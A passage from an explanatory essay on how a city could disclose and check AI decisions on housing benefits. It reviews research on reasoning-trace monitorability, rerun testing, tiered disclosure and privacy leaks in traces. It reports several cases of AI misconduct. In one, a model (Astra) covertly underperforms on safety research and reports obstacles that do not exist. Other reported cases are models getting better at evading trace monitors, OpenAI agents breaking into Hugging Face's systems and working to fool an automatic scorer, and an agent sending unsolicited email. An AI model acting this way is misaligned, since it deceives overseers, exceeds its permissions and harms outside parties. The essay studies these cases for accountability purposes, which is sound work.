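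People disagreed about what caused the decline. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra makes limited use of "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, feared that future models might reason almost entirely this way. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, OpenAI attributed the decline to greater capability and denied that the architecture or direct pressure on the traces had caused it. The post describes capability as a large part of the cause but probably not all of it. TNW (2026) noted that people on both sides of the disagreement had co-written the 2025 position paper.

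In November, OpenAI published *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), which measured how well models reason without a trace and how well they control the trace when they write one. Better basic language prediction and some architectural changes improved reasoning without a trace. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they become more intelligent. The March study had found that reinforcement learning reduced control, so the effect of reinforcement learning seems to depend on the model and the kind of training.

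The business magazine Inc. Russia notes that in some of the study's tests, models with more control over their traces were no better at avoiding detection. The ability to edit a trace therefore doesn't prove an intention to deceive. Still, OpenAI's next model continued the decline. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes the company's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading trace monitoring in some tests.

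None of these experiments used benefit claims, and most were designed to detect misconduct rather than the reasons behind an ordinary decision. They don't measure how faithful the traces from the city's system are. But they are a good reason not to treat a trace alone as proof of anything, especially if the city plans to upgrade to each new model.

### Would publishing traces spoil them?

Suppose the city publishes raw traces, and the journalist writes a story about one containing the remark that an applicant "sounds like a complainer". The city protests to the developer, which trains the next version until such remarks disappear.

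The training may have removed the prejudice, or it may have removed only the remark, so that the prejudice still affects decisions but nobody can read about it. The new traces look clean in either case, and the public has lost the evidence that alerted the journalist.

Developers take this danger seriously. OpenAI has committed to putting no direct training pressure on the traces of its frontier models, and the accidental grading worried people for the same reason. None of the studies tested whether publication would push developers into such training. It seems a fair guess that it would, since a supplier whose model embarrasses its customers will lose some of them.

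The city could also make the traces unreliable without the developer's help, by adding a line to the system prompt that asks for polite and neutral reasoning. If the March results are a guide, most models of that time would have ignored the request, but Astra might well follow it.

A common response is to leave the reasoning traces alone and publish a separate summary. The developer can then train the summary to be clear and courteous, while the traces, which only a few checkers read, can stay rude or muddled. This removes most of the public embarrassment, and so most of the developer's reason to tidy up the traces.

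Publishing summaries instead of traces doesn't remove all of the pressure on the traces. Redwood Research warns that training a model on its outputs can spill over into its traces, and thinks this may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading of traces. If the same model writes both texts, training it to write courteous summaries may also change its traces. Having a second model write the summaries avoids this, because training one model doesn't alter the other. But then somebody has to check a sample of the summaries against the traces, or the public will be reading summaries that may not match them.

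Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, report that training can also improve traces. Their method rewards a trace for being informative about the model's own output. The measure is mutual information, which is the uncertainty about the output minus the uncertainty that remains once one has read the trace:

I(trace; output) = H(output) − H(output | trace)

H is uncertainty, measured in bits. The method doesn't use a monitor, so it doesn't train the model to satisfy one. The researchers tried it on three models whose traces they had made less monitorable in different ways, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped with models whose traces had not been altered in this way.

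An informative trace need not give the true reason for a decision. The city refuses a fifth of its claims, so an observer who has not read the trace has about 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a claim succeeds. A trace consisting only of the word "refuse" or "approve" would remove all of that uncertainty, and so would a false reason that appeared in every refusal and no approval. Mutual information measures how well a trace predicts the decision, but the claimant wants to know what caused it.

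A more conventional option is to choose a different model. Earlier OpenAI research, as summarised by Inc. Russia, found that a smaller model with a long reasoning trace can sometimes match a larger one with a short trace. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing. The added cost may deter a company that handles millions of requests a day, but it probably shouldn't deter a city that handles 20,000 claims a year.

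On balance, the city does better to publish the decision record and keep the raw traces unaltered for checking. The claimant loses little, since the record already includes the register entry. But she then has to rely on a text written after the decision, so evidence that it gives the real reasons has to come from elsewhere.

### Rerunning the claim with one fact changed

The city can test the reasons in the record by giving the same version of the system the same file with a single change. If the system did refuse the claim because it added the son's wages, it should no longer refuse once the wages are removed. If the claimant meets all the other conditions, the stated reasons imply the following results.

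| Change to the file | Predicted result |
|---|---|
| Delete the son's register entry | Approval, since the income is 1,950 euros |
| Add his new lease | Approval, since Instruction 12 no longer counts him |
| Lower his wages from 950 to 600 euros | Approval, since the total is 2,550 euros |
| Correct the grammar on the form | Refusal |
| Move the household to an identical flat in another district | Refusal |

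Changing the son's wages helps show whether the system refused her because of income, as the record states, or because it refuses everyone who seems to have an undeclared adult at home. The first test can't distinguish these explanations, because deleting the register entry would produce an approval in either case. If the son's wages fell to 600 euros, a system that refused everyone who seemed to have an undeclared adult at home would still refuse her. The last two tests can reveal reasons the record doesn't mention.

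A single rerun is not enough, because a language model may answer differently each time. Suppose the city runs the original file 50 times and gets 50 refusals, then corrects the grammar and gets 41 refusals and nine approvals. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large, so the city can conclude that grammar affects the outcome and that the record is incomplete. Smaller effects need more runs. To detect reliably that a change moves the refusal rate from 16% to 10%, the city would need about 490 runs of each version, which is routine for a computer but would be impractical with human staff.

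OpenAI used the same kind of test on Astra and found that it did worse when a task was presented as safety research, which its traces had mostly not shown. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the company's account from November 2026. Researchers had noticed that when Astra worked on safety research, it abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that did not exist. Most of the traces contained no obvious decision to do worse, and the automatic monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned. So the researchers wrote matched coding tasks that differed in whether they were presented as safety research or as work on improving capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden marking criteria in the safety version and about 16% in the capabilities version.

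The comparison showed that the framing mattered, but not why. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz quotes, said there was no evidence of a strategy and suggested that the model might find the tasks dubious without wanting to refuse them openly. Similarly, rerunning the claimant's file can show that grammar affects the decision, but not how.

Reruns can also mislead when either of two reasons would be enough for a refusal. If the claimant also had too much in savings, deleting her son from the claim would leave the refusal in place, and a careless tester would conclude that his wages had never mattered. The tester can avoid this mistake by removing the savings first and then varying the wages. Some facts are hard to change alone. Moving the household to another district may alter the rent, so the test would no longer isolate the effect of the address.

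Only someone with access to the system can run these tests. A public test version would give claimants that access, but it would also let applicants try out false answers. Whenever a claimant disputes a refusal, the city could instead rerun her case with a standard set of changes and attach the results to her record. This would give her better evidence than the city's description of its reasons, though she would still have to trust the city to run the tests honestly.

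### Comparing cases and looking inside the model

Outsiders who can't run the system can still compare its decisions. Suppose the journalist finds 200 applicants from the north of the city and 200 from the south who all sent a landlord's letter instead of a lease. The system accepted 160 of the northern letters and 120 of the southern ones. It gave the same reason for all 80 southern refusals, that the letter is not sufficient proof. Each refusal looks reasonable when read alone, but comparing the two groups suggests that the applicant's district may be affecting the decisions.

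The pattern doesn't prove that the address affected the decisions. Southern landlords may write vaguer letters, or more of them may forget the date, and the records can't show whether this is the reason unless they describe the letters in some detail. But the journalist now has a specific question for the city, which the city can answer by rerunning the southern files with northern addresses. Comparing thousands of decisions can reveal a suspicious pattern, and rerunning a particular file can then test its cause.

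Comparing cases is little help to a person whose case is unusual. If only one claimant has a son who works on a ship and comes home for two months a year, there is nobody to compare her with.

Researchers can also examine the computations inside the model. They can train a probe, a small program that detects from the model's internal numbers whether the model is representing a piece of information, such as the applicant's nationality. If a probe finds nationality in a model whose trace never mentions it, that is a reason for suspicion, but a model can represent a fact without using it. To test whether the model uses the fact, researchers have to alter the numbers that represent it and see whether the decision changes. This is a rerun with the change made inside the model instead of in the file.

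This requires access to the model's internals and specialists to interpret them. A city that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have that access. Developers now have more reason to invest in this method. Financial Express reports that OpenAI is looking into monitoring internal activity instead of relying on traces alone, and OpenAI concludes that checks on its models need to go beyond the trace. But for a benefit office, reruns are cheaper and give an answer that a claimant can understand.

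### Are officials any easier to inspect?

The official who used to decide these claims also wrote his reasons after making up his mind, so all this may seem a lot to ask of a machine. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement: AI and the Scrutable State*, suggests that AI could eventually do better than officials in this respect. He argues that courts and legislators have long struggled to understand expert agencies, so they have checked whether an agency followed the right procedure more than whether its decision was right. He writes that progress in understanding and overseeing AI systems may one day permit "forms of substantive verification impossible with human administrators".

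He calls this possibility speculative, but part of it already looks sound. An official can't decide the claimant's case again, with the son's lease added, as if he had never seen it, let alone do so 50 times. The city could send altered files to 50 different officials, but it would have to separate the effect of the lease from the differences between the officials. If it has kept the version of the AI system it used, it can change the lease and hold everything else constant.

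The case for the written reasons is much weaker. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments gave officials the same tests, so we can't tell from them whether a benefit officer would mention a hint more or less than 25% of the time. An official also has some advantages as a source of reasons, because a court can question him under oath and punish him if he lies, and colleagues may remember what he said about the case at the time. A model asked to explain an old decision just writes another rationale.

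Caputo distinguishes whether outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision ("decisional scrutability") from whether they can identify who answers for it ("responsibility scrutability"). Even perfect knowledge of the model's internals would provide only decisional scrutability. The claimant's record provides responsibility scrutability by naming the head of the housing-benefit office as the person who answers for the decision.

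O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, published on the legal website Lawfare in November, warn that "unmonitorable AI undermines accountability". They insist that AI must not become harder to scrutinise as it becomes more capable. They begin with the incidents of summer 2026, in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems. A program that decides housing claims is very different from agents that act for days with little supervision, and a city can limit its system to a few registers and a yes-or-no result. But the city may well buy the same underlying models, whose traces are becoming less informative.

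The warning is compatible with Caputo's hope, because it concerns what happens if AI systems become more capable without the better methods of inspection he has in mind. On the evidence so far, an AI system's decisions are easier to test than an official's, but its written reasons have not proved any more trustworthy than the official's.

The advantage in testing also depends on record-keeping. Caputo proposes that agencies keep a dossier on each AI system, documenting its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. The city's dossier would have to include a working copy of version 3.2, or a contract that obliges the supplier to keep one, for at least as long as claimants can object. If the supplier withdraws the version in June and the claimant objects in the sixth week after her refusal on 12 May, the city can rerun her file only on a different system, and the result will be weak evidence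 of why the old one refused her.

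## Deciding who may see what

The city now holds four kinds of material about the refused claim: the decision record, the log of actions, the raw trace and a stored copy of version 3.2 on which it can rerun the claimant's file. If the city put all of this online, a claimant, a journalist and a rival software company would use the same files for different purposes, and some of those uses would do harm.

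### What each group wants to know

The claimant wants to know why the city refused her and what would change the result. Her own record is enough for that, and she can act on it by sending the lease or filing an objection. The danger is gaming, which means using knowledge of how decisions are made to win an undeserved result. A mother whose son still lives at home could read a similar record and submit someone else's lease. The claimant can also see from the record what her son earns, which he may have wanted to keep private.

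The general public and the press want to know whether the system works and treats similar people alike. They can compare cases, write stories and vote against the council. The records describe people's wages and families, so the city needs privacy safeguards before it publishes them. A large archive also makes unfair stories easy to write. A system that is right 99% of the time still makes 200 mistakes in 20,000 decisions, and a journalist could report only the ten most absurd. The city can answer such a story properly only if it has also published the overall figures.

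Researchers want thousands of machine-readable records and, ideally, a copy of the system to run, so that they could detect even a slight bias between two districts. But bulk data is easier to link to named people, and applicants who obtained a working copy could search for the answers that get them approved. Advocacy groups are more interested in finding people to represent and rules to challenge. Some also have money at stake. A landlords' association, for example, might want to know which tenants are about to lose their benefit.

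A competitor wants to know how the city's system works so that it can copy the system or build a better one. Copying may hurt the developer, but a company hoping to win the next contract has the technical skill to find faults in the present system and a strong motive to look for them, though it also has a motive to exaggerate them.

Inside the benefit office, a caseworker needs enough detail to correct a wrong decision, and an engineer needs enough to find out why the system made it. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology organisation who build systems in which several language models work together. One participant wanted developers to see the inner workings. Another thought summaries served end users better, and a third wanted audit logs that both groups could follow step by step. This is weak evidence of what a claimant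 needs, since all 13 were builders. The main harm from staff access is snooping, such as an official looking up his former wife's income. But a caseworker who can see both the trace and the published record may be the first to notice that the two differ.

Regulators want to know whether the city obeys the law, and they can demand answers and order changes. Giving them access to everything carries the least risk of gaming or copying. But it helps informal monitoring the least, because regulators have few staff and the public has to trust their account of what they saw.

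### Different material for different readers

Differentiated disclosure means giving each audience different parts of the same information, or different levels of detail. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) make the fullest recent case for it in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*. A principal-agent problem arises when an agent, who is supposed to act for a principal, pursues his own interests instead. Here the public is the principal and the operator is the agent. An operator who claims that secrecy prevents gaming or protects a trade secret may be right, or he may be hiding shoddy work, and outsiders can't tell which. Cofone and Strandburg conclude that operators should not be free to decide for themselves what to disclose.

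They call disclosure to the general public the "gold standard", but depart from it because applicants and competitors can also read whatever is public. If applicants or competitors could do real damage with a particular detail, it can go to an independent auditor, an expert agency or a court instead. A judge can let the claimant's lawyer and technical expert see a document but forbid them to pass it on. Some other material, such as computer code with the sensitive parts removed, is harmless to publish but means little to most people, so it should go to experts as well as the public.

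Disclosure can also happen in stages. Cofone and Strandburg would start with two things that raise no legitimate worry about gaming or copying. The first is how outcomes differ between groups, such as the approval rates in the north and south of the city. The second is the error profile, which is how a system's mistakes divide between wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and between groups of people. Knowing that the system wrongly refuses more southerners than northerners doesn't help anyone forge a better lease. If the figures look bad and the city has no good explanation, it has to release more.

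The city may not know its error profile, since a wrong refusal looks just like a correct one until somebody checks. It could estimate one by having officials investigate a random sample of decisions from scratch. Cofone and Strandburg accept approximate figures if the operator also publishes its method, and they treat a failure to produce any figures as a warning sign. That standard seems fair for a system that refuses 4,000 households a year.

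The obvious objection to selective access is that it lets the operator choose its critics. If the benefit office decides which researchers are "qualified" to read traces, it will be tempted to prefer those who criticized it least in the past. Researchers who want to be invited back therefore have a reason to write gentler reports, and readers can't check those reports against traces they aren't allowed to see.

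Cofone and Strandburg acknowledge that intermediaries bring their own principal-agent problems. They suggest using expert agencies mainly to oversee private companies, paying attention to who funds auditors, and perhaps placing representatives of affected groups under a legal duty of loyalty. These precautions are sensible, but they don't help much if the operator still chooses who gets access. Someone else has to decide who qualifies, using criteria set before anything goes wrong. A substantial body of material also has to be open to everyone.

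### Secrets that rivals could copy

Companies that build decision systems argue that if they had to reveal the details, rivals could copy the work without paying for it. A company that expects this will invest less in its next system, and the public will get worse systems.

Cofone and Strandburg take this argument seriously for some commercial products but find it weak for most public ones. If the city's own staff wrote Instruction 12, there is no investment to recover through sales. If a contractor built the system to order, the price already covers development. The argument is more plausible when the city buys a finished product that the developer also sells elsewhere, but even then the developer may recover its investment through its head start, a patent or copyright.

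They add that trade secrets normally last only a limited time. A rival can buy a new machine, take it apart and learn how it works, which takes longer if the machine is more complicated. Nobody can do this with a benefit system, because each claimant sees one decision and only the city sees all 20,000. The secret can therefore last longer than is reasonable to reward the developer's investment. Customers also find it hard to judge the quality of a decision system, even after using it for years, so without disclosure a developer may earn more by making a system look good than by making it decide well.

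Raw reasoning traces are a harder case because they are themselves valuable to rivals. Unlike a rule, which only describes what the system does, a trace is a worked example, and a company that collects enough of them can train its own model to imitate them. DeepSeek did this openly in January 2025, when it trained smaller models on text produced by its own R1. A rival could do the same with traces from a developer that had spent heavily on reinforcement learning, for little more than the price of the queries. Traces would be easy to copy, so the complaint that decision systems are too hard to copy doesn't apply to them. When OpenAI hid the raw traces of its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it named competitive advantage among its reasons, and that reason is plausible.

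Withholding traces still doesn't justify withholding everything else. The city can publish its rules, the error profile, its data sources, its test methods and the decision records without revealing any worked examples of the model's reasoning. It can also give the claimant the log of her own case and the results of reruns.

Developers differ in how much of a model's reasoning they show users. OpenAI replaced o1's raw traces with summaries written by a model, and Anthropic and Google also moved to summaries in 2025, while DeepSeek showed R1's traces in full. OpenAI was still guarding raw traces in August 2026, when it limited how many extracts invited investigators could print. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, on their own computers can read everything it writes. Developers can change what they show with each new model, so a city buying one in late 2026 should write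 into the contract its access to the traces and its right to show them to a court.

### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a controversial question. Willison (2025), an independent software developer and blogger, describes in *Grok* how he checked this. He paid $22.50 for a month's access and asked the model which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, demanding a one-word answer.

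He reproduced the behaviour on his first attempt. The visible trace included a web search for Musk's stance and a search of the social network X for his posts on the subject, which together returned ten web pages and 19 posts. The trace also contained the remark that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". The answer was "Israel". When another user asked the same question, the trace showed the model searching for Grok's earlier statements, and it then answered "Palestine".

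Willison guessed that Grok had looked for Musk's opinion to adopt because it already had the information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. He made this guess after finding no support for the simplest explanation, that xAI had told the model to follow its owner. Grok supplied its system prompt and search tool instructions on request, and neither mentioned Musk. The system prompt did tell the model to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question.

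Rewording the question supported this guess. When Willison asked whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, the model ran three web searches and two searches of X and produced a long comparison of both sides. An instruction to consult Musk on every controversial subject should have affected both versions. But this was a single comparison, and the model's answers varied anyway.

On 15 July, xAI gave much the same explanation in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces. The company wrote that the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said. xAI changed the system prompt and published the change on GitHub. The new line required answers to come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

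In *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* (2025), Willison quotes his comment to the Associated Press, which had covered the story, that he would need transparency before building software on the model. A city needs the same transparency before choosing a supplier.

Four days passed between Willison's post and the published correction, and people outside xAI could investigate without its permission. The search query was the most revealing part of the trace. It recorded what the system had done, so nobody had to trust the model's account of its reasons. If xAI had shown only the model's searches and withheld the rest of the trace, users would still have noticed the behavior. Finding the cause took more work, and outsiders still had to take xAI's word for its explanation.

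### An unwanted email to Rob Pike

AI Village is a public experiment in which language models use computers, send emails and work towards goals set by the non-profit Sage. On 25 December 2025 the goal was to do random acts of kindness. Rob Pike, a software engineer who helped create the programming language Go, received a long thank-you email signed by Claude Opus 4.5. He was furious and said so publicly.

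In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, Willison (2025) reconstructed what had happened from the project's published records. He couldn't easily find the email in the website's replay of the day, but noticed that the page was loading what looked like full transcripts. He saved the files and had an AI coding tool search them for Pike's name and put the relevant entries in order.

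The agent had found Pike's address at 18:37 using a trick that reveals the email address behind a GitHub contribution. It reported at 18:43 that it had sent the message after several interrupted attempts. The entries also showed that it had already thanked two other well-known programmers and was choosing a fourth. Willison removed the email addresses before he published the timeline.

AI Village's co-founder Adam Binksmith replied that the team had now told the agents not to send unsolicited emails, and admitted that it should probably have done so earlier. The project had reported in November that its agents had sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, and that most of them contained errors. That report had been public for a month, but the team changed the instructions only after one angry recipient attracted attention.

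So Pike raised the alarm because he had received the email, not because of anything in the logs. But the logs let a stranger find out within a day or so how the email got there and who else had received one, without asking Sage for anything. They were hard to use, though. Gizmodo called the archive "headache-inducing", and a reader without Willison's skills would probably have given up. By June 2026 the project offered a readable summary of each goal, as in AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), but a language model writes the summaries, and they carry a warning that they may be inaccurate.

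### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an attack by AI agents that began with a malicious dataset. The company used AI tools to analyse its record of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. Within hours it could reconstruct the timeline and identify which credentials the agents had touched, but it did not know which model the agents ran on.

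The agents belonged to OpenAI, which didn't know this either. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI then contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data, on 16 July according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and a day later according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. An internal alert on 19 July pointed OpenAI towards its own agents, and it publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July. For about a week, Hugging Face knew about the attack but had no access to the traces that could have identified the attacker, which OpenAI held without having noticed the attack.

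The actions alone also gave a misleading idea of the agents' motive. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model must break into software through a specified weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the agents had been looking for the test answers in Hugging Face's datasets and might not have considered this cheating.

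METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI systems, later read the agents' reasoning with a researcher from Redwood Research and came to a different view. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts with raw traces and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. The agents had worked out how to produce the answers well before they attacked Hugging Face. They mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by cheating. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI's scorer did not do this.

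This motive is less innocent than the one reported in July, and no one could have learned it from the 17,000 recorded actions. The finding calls for caution because the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and one of the models they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. But the attacking agents' messages to one another also support it, since they show that the agents devoted whole projects to fooling the scorer.

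OpenAI set conditions on METR's access. Three people worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period they could examine and excluded its own response to the incident and its planned remedies. It could also remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private version included more than 100 extracts from raw traces. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property, and the investigators had to paraphrase others.

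OpenAI did invite the team back twice and supplied more data after they pointed out gaps. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000, and it said its report noted any removals by OpenAI that were important to its conclusions. But METR's own account supports the objection to selective access. It acknowledged that it depends on good relations with AI companies and had worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future. It wrote that such considerations affected judgement calls in drafting and editing, but it stood by its conclusions.

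Everyone else had to rely on what OpenAI and METR chose to publish. Forlini noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it had given the agents, and METR described the instructions only in general terms. OpenAI also published a timeline with short extracts it had selected from the agents' reasoning. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and to judge whether the developer's remedies would work. The terms of the August investigation ruled out judging the remedies.

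However, publishing every transcript immediately would have been reckless. The agents had shared 14 working credentials for Hugging Face accounts, and anyone who read the transcripts before Hugging Face cancelled those credentials could have used them. Most of that danger disappears once the credentials stop working, so it is a good reason to delay publication but a poor reason to keep the transcripts secret permanently.

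Hugging Face does not clearly belong to any of the usual audiences either. It was neither a customer of the system that attacked it nor the subject of a decision, and nobody would have thought of giving it access before the attack. Rules for AI agents that can act outside their operator's premises need to provide for victims whom nobody can name in advance. They could, for example, require the operator to search its own logs when another organisation reports an attack.

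### Sharing out the city's material

The city's system is much narrower in scope, so its council can name most of the audiences in advance. The council should set out in a public rule what each audience may see, and let an outside body, such as an ombudsman, decide who qualifies as a researcher. Someone who had published a harsh study would then have the same chance of access as anyone else. The city could withhold part of its rules from the public only if that part met Cofone and Strandburg's test for a genuine risk of gaming, and the outside body would still see it.

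| Audience | Material shown | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Her full decision record, the log of her case and the results of any reruns | She knows the facts of her own life and needs evidence for an objection |
| General public and press | Rules, system prompt, error profile, approval rates by group, and decision records without identifying details | They can compare cases, and the city can't choose who reads them |
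| Researchers and advocacy groups | The public material in bulk; for approved researchers, also a supervised test version and a sample of traces | They can find patterns and test causes, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Competitors | The public material only | They can point out faults and offer something better without copying traces |
| Benefit-office staff | Records and logs of the cases they handle; traces for those who check the system | They have to correct mistakes, and narrower access limits snooping |
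| Regulators, ombudsman and courts | Everything, including raw traces and the stored version of the system | They can check whether the material given to the others is complete and honest |

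## Protecting the people described in the records

The public version of the city's decision records should not identify anyone. Deleting names and addresses is easy, but the facts that justify a decision are often the ones people would least like strangers to know. Readers can't understand why the claimant was refused without knowing the household's income and the dispute about who lives in her home, and half of that information is about her son, who never applied.

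Approvals can be even riskier. Suppose the benefit policy ignores a husband's income if a court has barred him from the home for violence. A good rationale for the approval has to mention the court order, or a reader would think the city forgot to count his wages. If the record also names the district the wife has moved to, it may help him find her. The phrase "household meets the conditions" would protect her much better, but nobody could use it to check the decision.

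A decision record can do harm in three ways. It can state a private fact outright. A reader can combine several harmless details to identify the person it describes. And an explanation of how a model reached its result can reveal something about the people in its training data.

### Putting the names back

Suppose the public file describes each refusal by district (40 of them), age band (8), sex (2) and ground for refusal (25). That allows 40 × 8 × 2 × 25 = 16,000 combinations for only 4,000 refusals. If the refusals spread evenly and at random, the chance that no other refusal shares a particular record's combination is

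(1 − 1/16,000)^3,999 ≈ 0.78.

About 78% of the records, or 3,100 households, would therefore be unique, although none of the four details would identify anybody alone.

A unique record still identifies someone only to a reader who knows enough to pick it out. A neighbour who knows the claimant's district, age and sex, but not why the city refused her, has about six records to choose from. If refusals were spread evenly, those three details would single out only about 0.2% of them. But a colleague who knows the same details and has heard her complain about the city counting her son also knows why it refused her, so he can probably find her record and read what she earns. People who already know the claimant, such as relatives, employers, landlords and former husbands, are the best able to identify her record.

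The city could leave out sex and use four age bands and five broad grounds. That would leave 800 combinations, averaging five refusals each, and the share of unique records would fall to (1 − 1/800)^3,999, or about 0.7%, which is 27 households instead of 3,100.

Real people aren't spread evenly across the categories, though, so the average of 0.7% mostly describes people who resemble their neighbours. Suppose a student district has 100 refusals, and only two concern people over 65. Unless the city refused both on the same broad ground, each has a unique record even with the coarser categories. The same problem affects a family with seven children, or the few speakers of a minority language if the record mentions their need for an interpreter.

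The city should therefore count the actual records in each combination, and merge or withhold the small groups. Even a large group doesn't protect its members if the same private fact is true of all of them. If every refusal of a pensioner in one district was for undeclared savings, anyone who knows that a pensioner there was refused the benefit also knows why.

### What explanations reveal about training data

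An explanation can expose people whose data trained a model, even if they don't appear in any published record. In a membership inference attack, someone who already has a person's data tries to find out whether the developer trained the model on it. This matters when being in the training data is sensitive, for example if a city trained a fraud model on households it had investigated.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick tested such attacks in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019), using six datasets, including shopping histories, hospital stays in Texas, census data and the records of diabetic patients. The main explanations they studied were lists of numbers showing how strongly each input influenced the result. A model's predictions tend to be more certain for examples it was trained on, so small changes to those inputs affect the result less and the numbers vary less. The attack classed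 a record as training data if the variation was below a threshold. Half of the test records were training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers ran 100 attacks on each dataset.

The attack beat guessing on the shopping histories and the Texas hospital stays, but not on the census data or the diabetic patients. This is probably because some models had memorised their training data. The Texas model was correct on 98% of its training records but only 52% of new ones, while the census model scored 85% on both. LIME and SmoothGrad, two methods that explain a result by trying many altered inputs, gave the attacker no advantage. Shokri and colleagues suspect that these methods protect privacy because their explanations describe the model less accurately.

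Explaining a result by pointing to similar cases was far worse for privacy. The researchers trained simpler models on about 2,000 examples each and had every explanation list the five most influential training records. When they asked for an explanation of a training record, the five included that record itself for 21% of the census data and 63% of the diabetic patients. The explanations revealed all of the handful of patients under ten. Minorities were often more exposed, but not always. In the census data, the explanations revealed 40% of Asian and Pacific Islander people and 16% of Black people, compared with 21% overall.

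Later researchers studied attacks that reveal more than membership. *DeepLeak* (2026) lists some that infer a person's race or gender from an explanation and others that reconstruct a model's private inputs.

The claimant's record carries little risk of this kind. It cites a register entry and Instruction 12 and contains no influence scores. Also, a language model that the city rents was probably never trained on the city's files. The risk becomes serious if the city trains a model on past claims and then justifies a refusal by showing the claimant five similar households.

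### Personal data in reasoning traces

The city keeps raw traces from the public partly so that nobody has a reason to tidy them up. Privacy is another good reason to withhold them. In *Leaky Thoughts*, Green, Gubri and colleagues (2025) invented 20 people with 26 personal details each, such as age and health conditions. They asked models whether to share a particular detail in situations such as booking a restaurant, and told the models to use placeholders for these details in their reasoning.

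The eight reasoning models in this test mostly did not follow the instruction. Between 19% and 78% of their traces contained real personal data, depending on the model. The researchers examined 100 of these traces and found that about three-quarters of the leaks just repeated a single fact. For example, a model asked about someone's age tends to write the age down before reasoning about whether to reveal it.

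The absence of private data in an answer is therefore no evidence that the reasoning trace is free of it. When Green and colleagues made three models reason for 1,050 tokens instead of 175, the answers revealed less private data, but the share of traces containing it rose by about 12 percentage points. Replacing the data with placeholders before the model answered made the answers about 8 points less useful on average. The city could avoid that loss by letting the model finish and then redacting a copy of the trace.

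That study tested only old, open models. Newer work has found similar results. *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages* (Otroshi Shahreza, 2026) used invented records in settings that included a municipal social service. In tests where a user sought other people's data, between 3% and 49% of complete replies, depending on the model, contained protected data only in the trace. Telling the models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference. Most of the models reasoned in English and sometimes translated details from German, French or Italian records, so a filter that looks for the original words could miss those details.

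Automatic redaction is unreliable for other reasons too. Ahrend, Eder and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Reasoning Traces*, found that asking six models to reason step by step raised the average rate of leaks from 52.3% to 86.3%. Their prompts asked for the personal data, so these figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary benefit claim would cause a leak. Their comparison of automatic filters is more useful to the city. They found that no filter was best for every model.

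A filter also can't search for a fact that was never in the file. A model might write that the applicant is probably pregnant, based on payments to a clinic and a request for a larger flat. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) tested whether models combine scattered fragments into such sensitive conclusions. For four models, the conclusion appeared in the trace but not the answer in 11% of cases.

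Training may work better than instructions alone. In *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six fairly small models to follow instructions about the style and format of their reasoning. Although the training examples had nothing to do with privacy, privacy scores rose by about 22 points on average in two tests. Usefulness sometimes fell as a result.

OpenAI welcomed models' poor control over their traces as good for safety, but Puerto and colleagues argue that the same weakness causes the privacy problem. They point out that they did not train their models to satisfy a monitor, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. Still, a model that can leave a claimant's illness out of its trace on request may also be able to leave out that the illness affected its decision, which would make the trace less reliable as evidence.

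Logs need similar care. Schneier (2026) reports in *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* that researchers found personal data and credentials in publicly shared session logs, in parts the logs' owners could not read. A city that wants to publish anything from its logs should start with a short list of permitted entries, such as the names of the registers consulted, instead of publishing the whole log and trying to remove what is private.

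### What each safeguard costs the monitor

The city can protect people in several ways, and each of them makes faults harder to find.

| Safeguard | Protection | Cost to informal monitoring |
|---|---|---|
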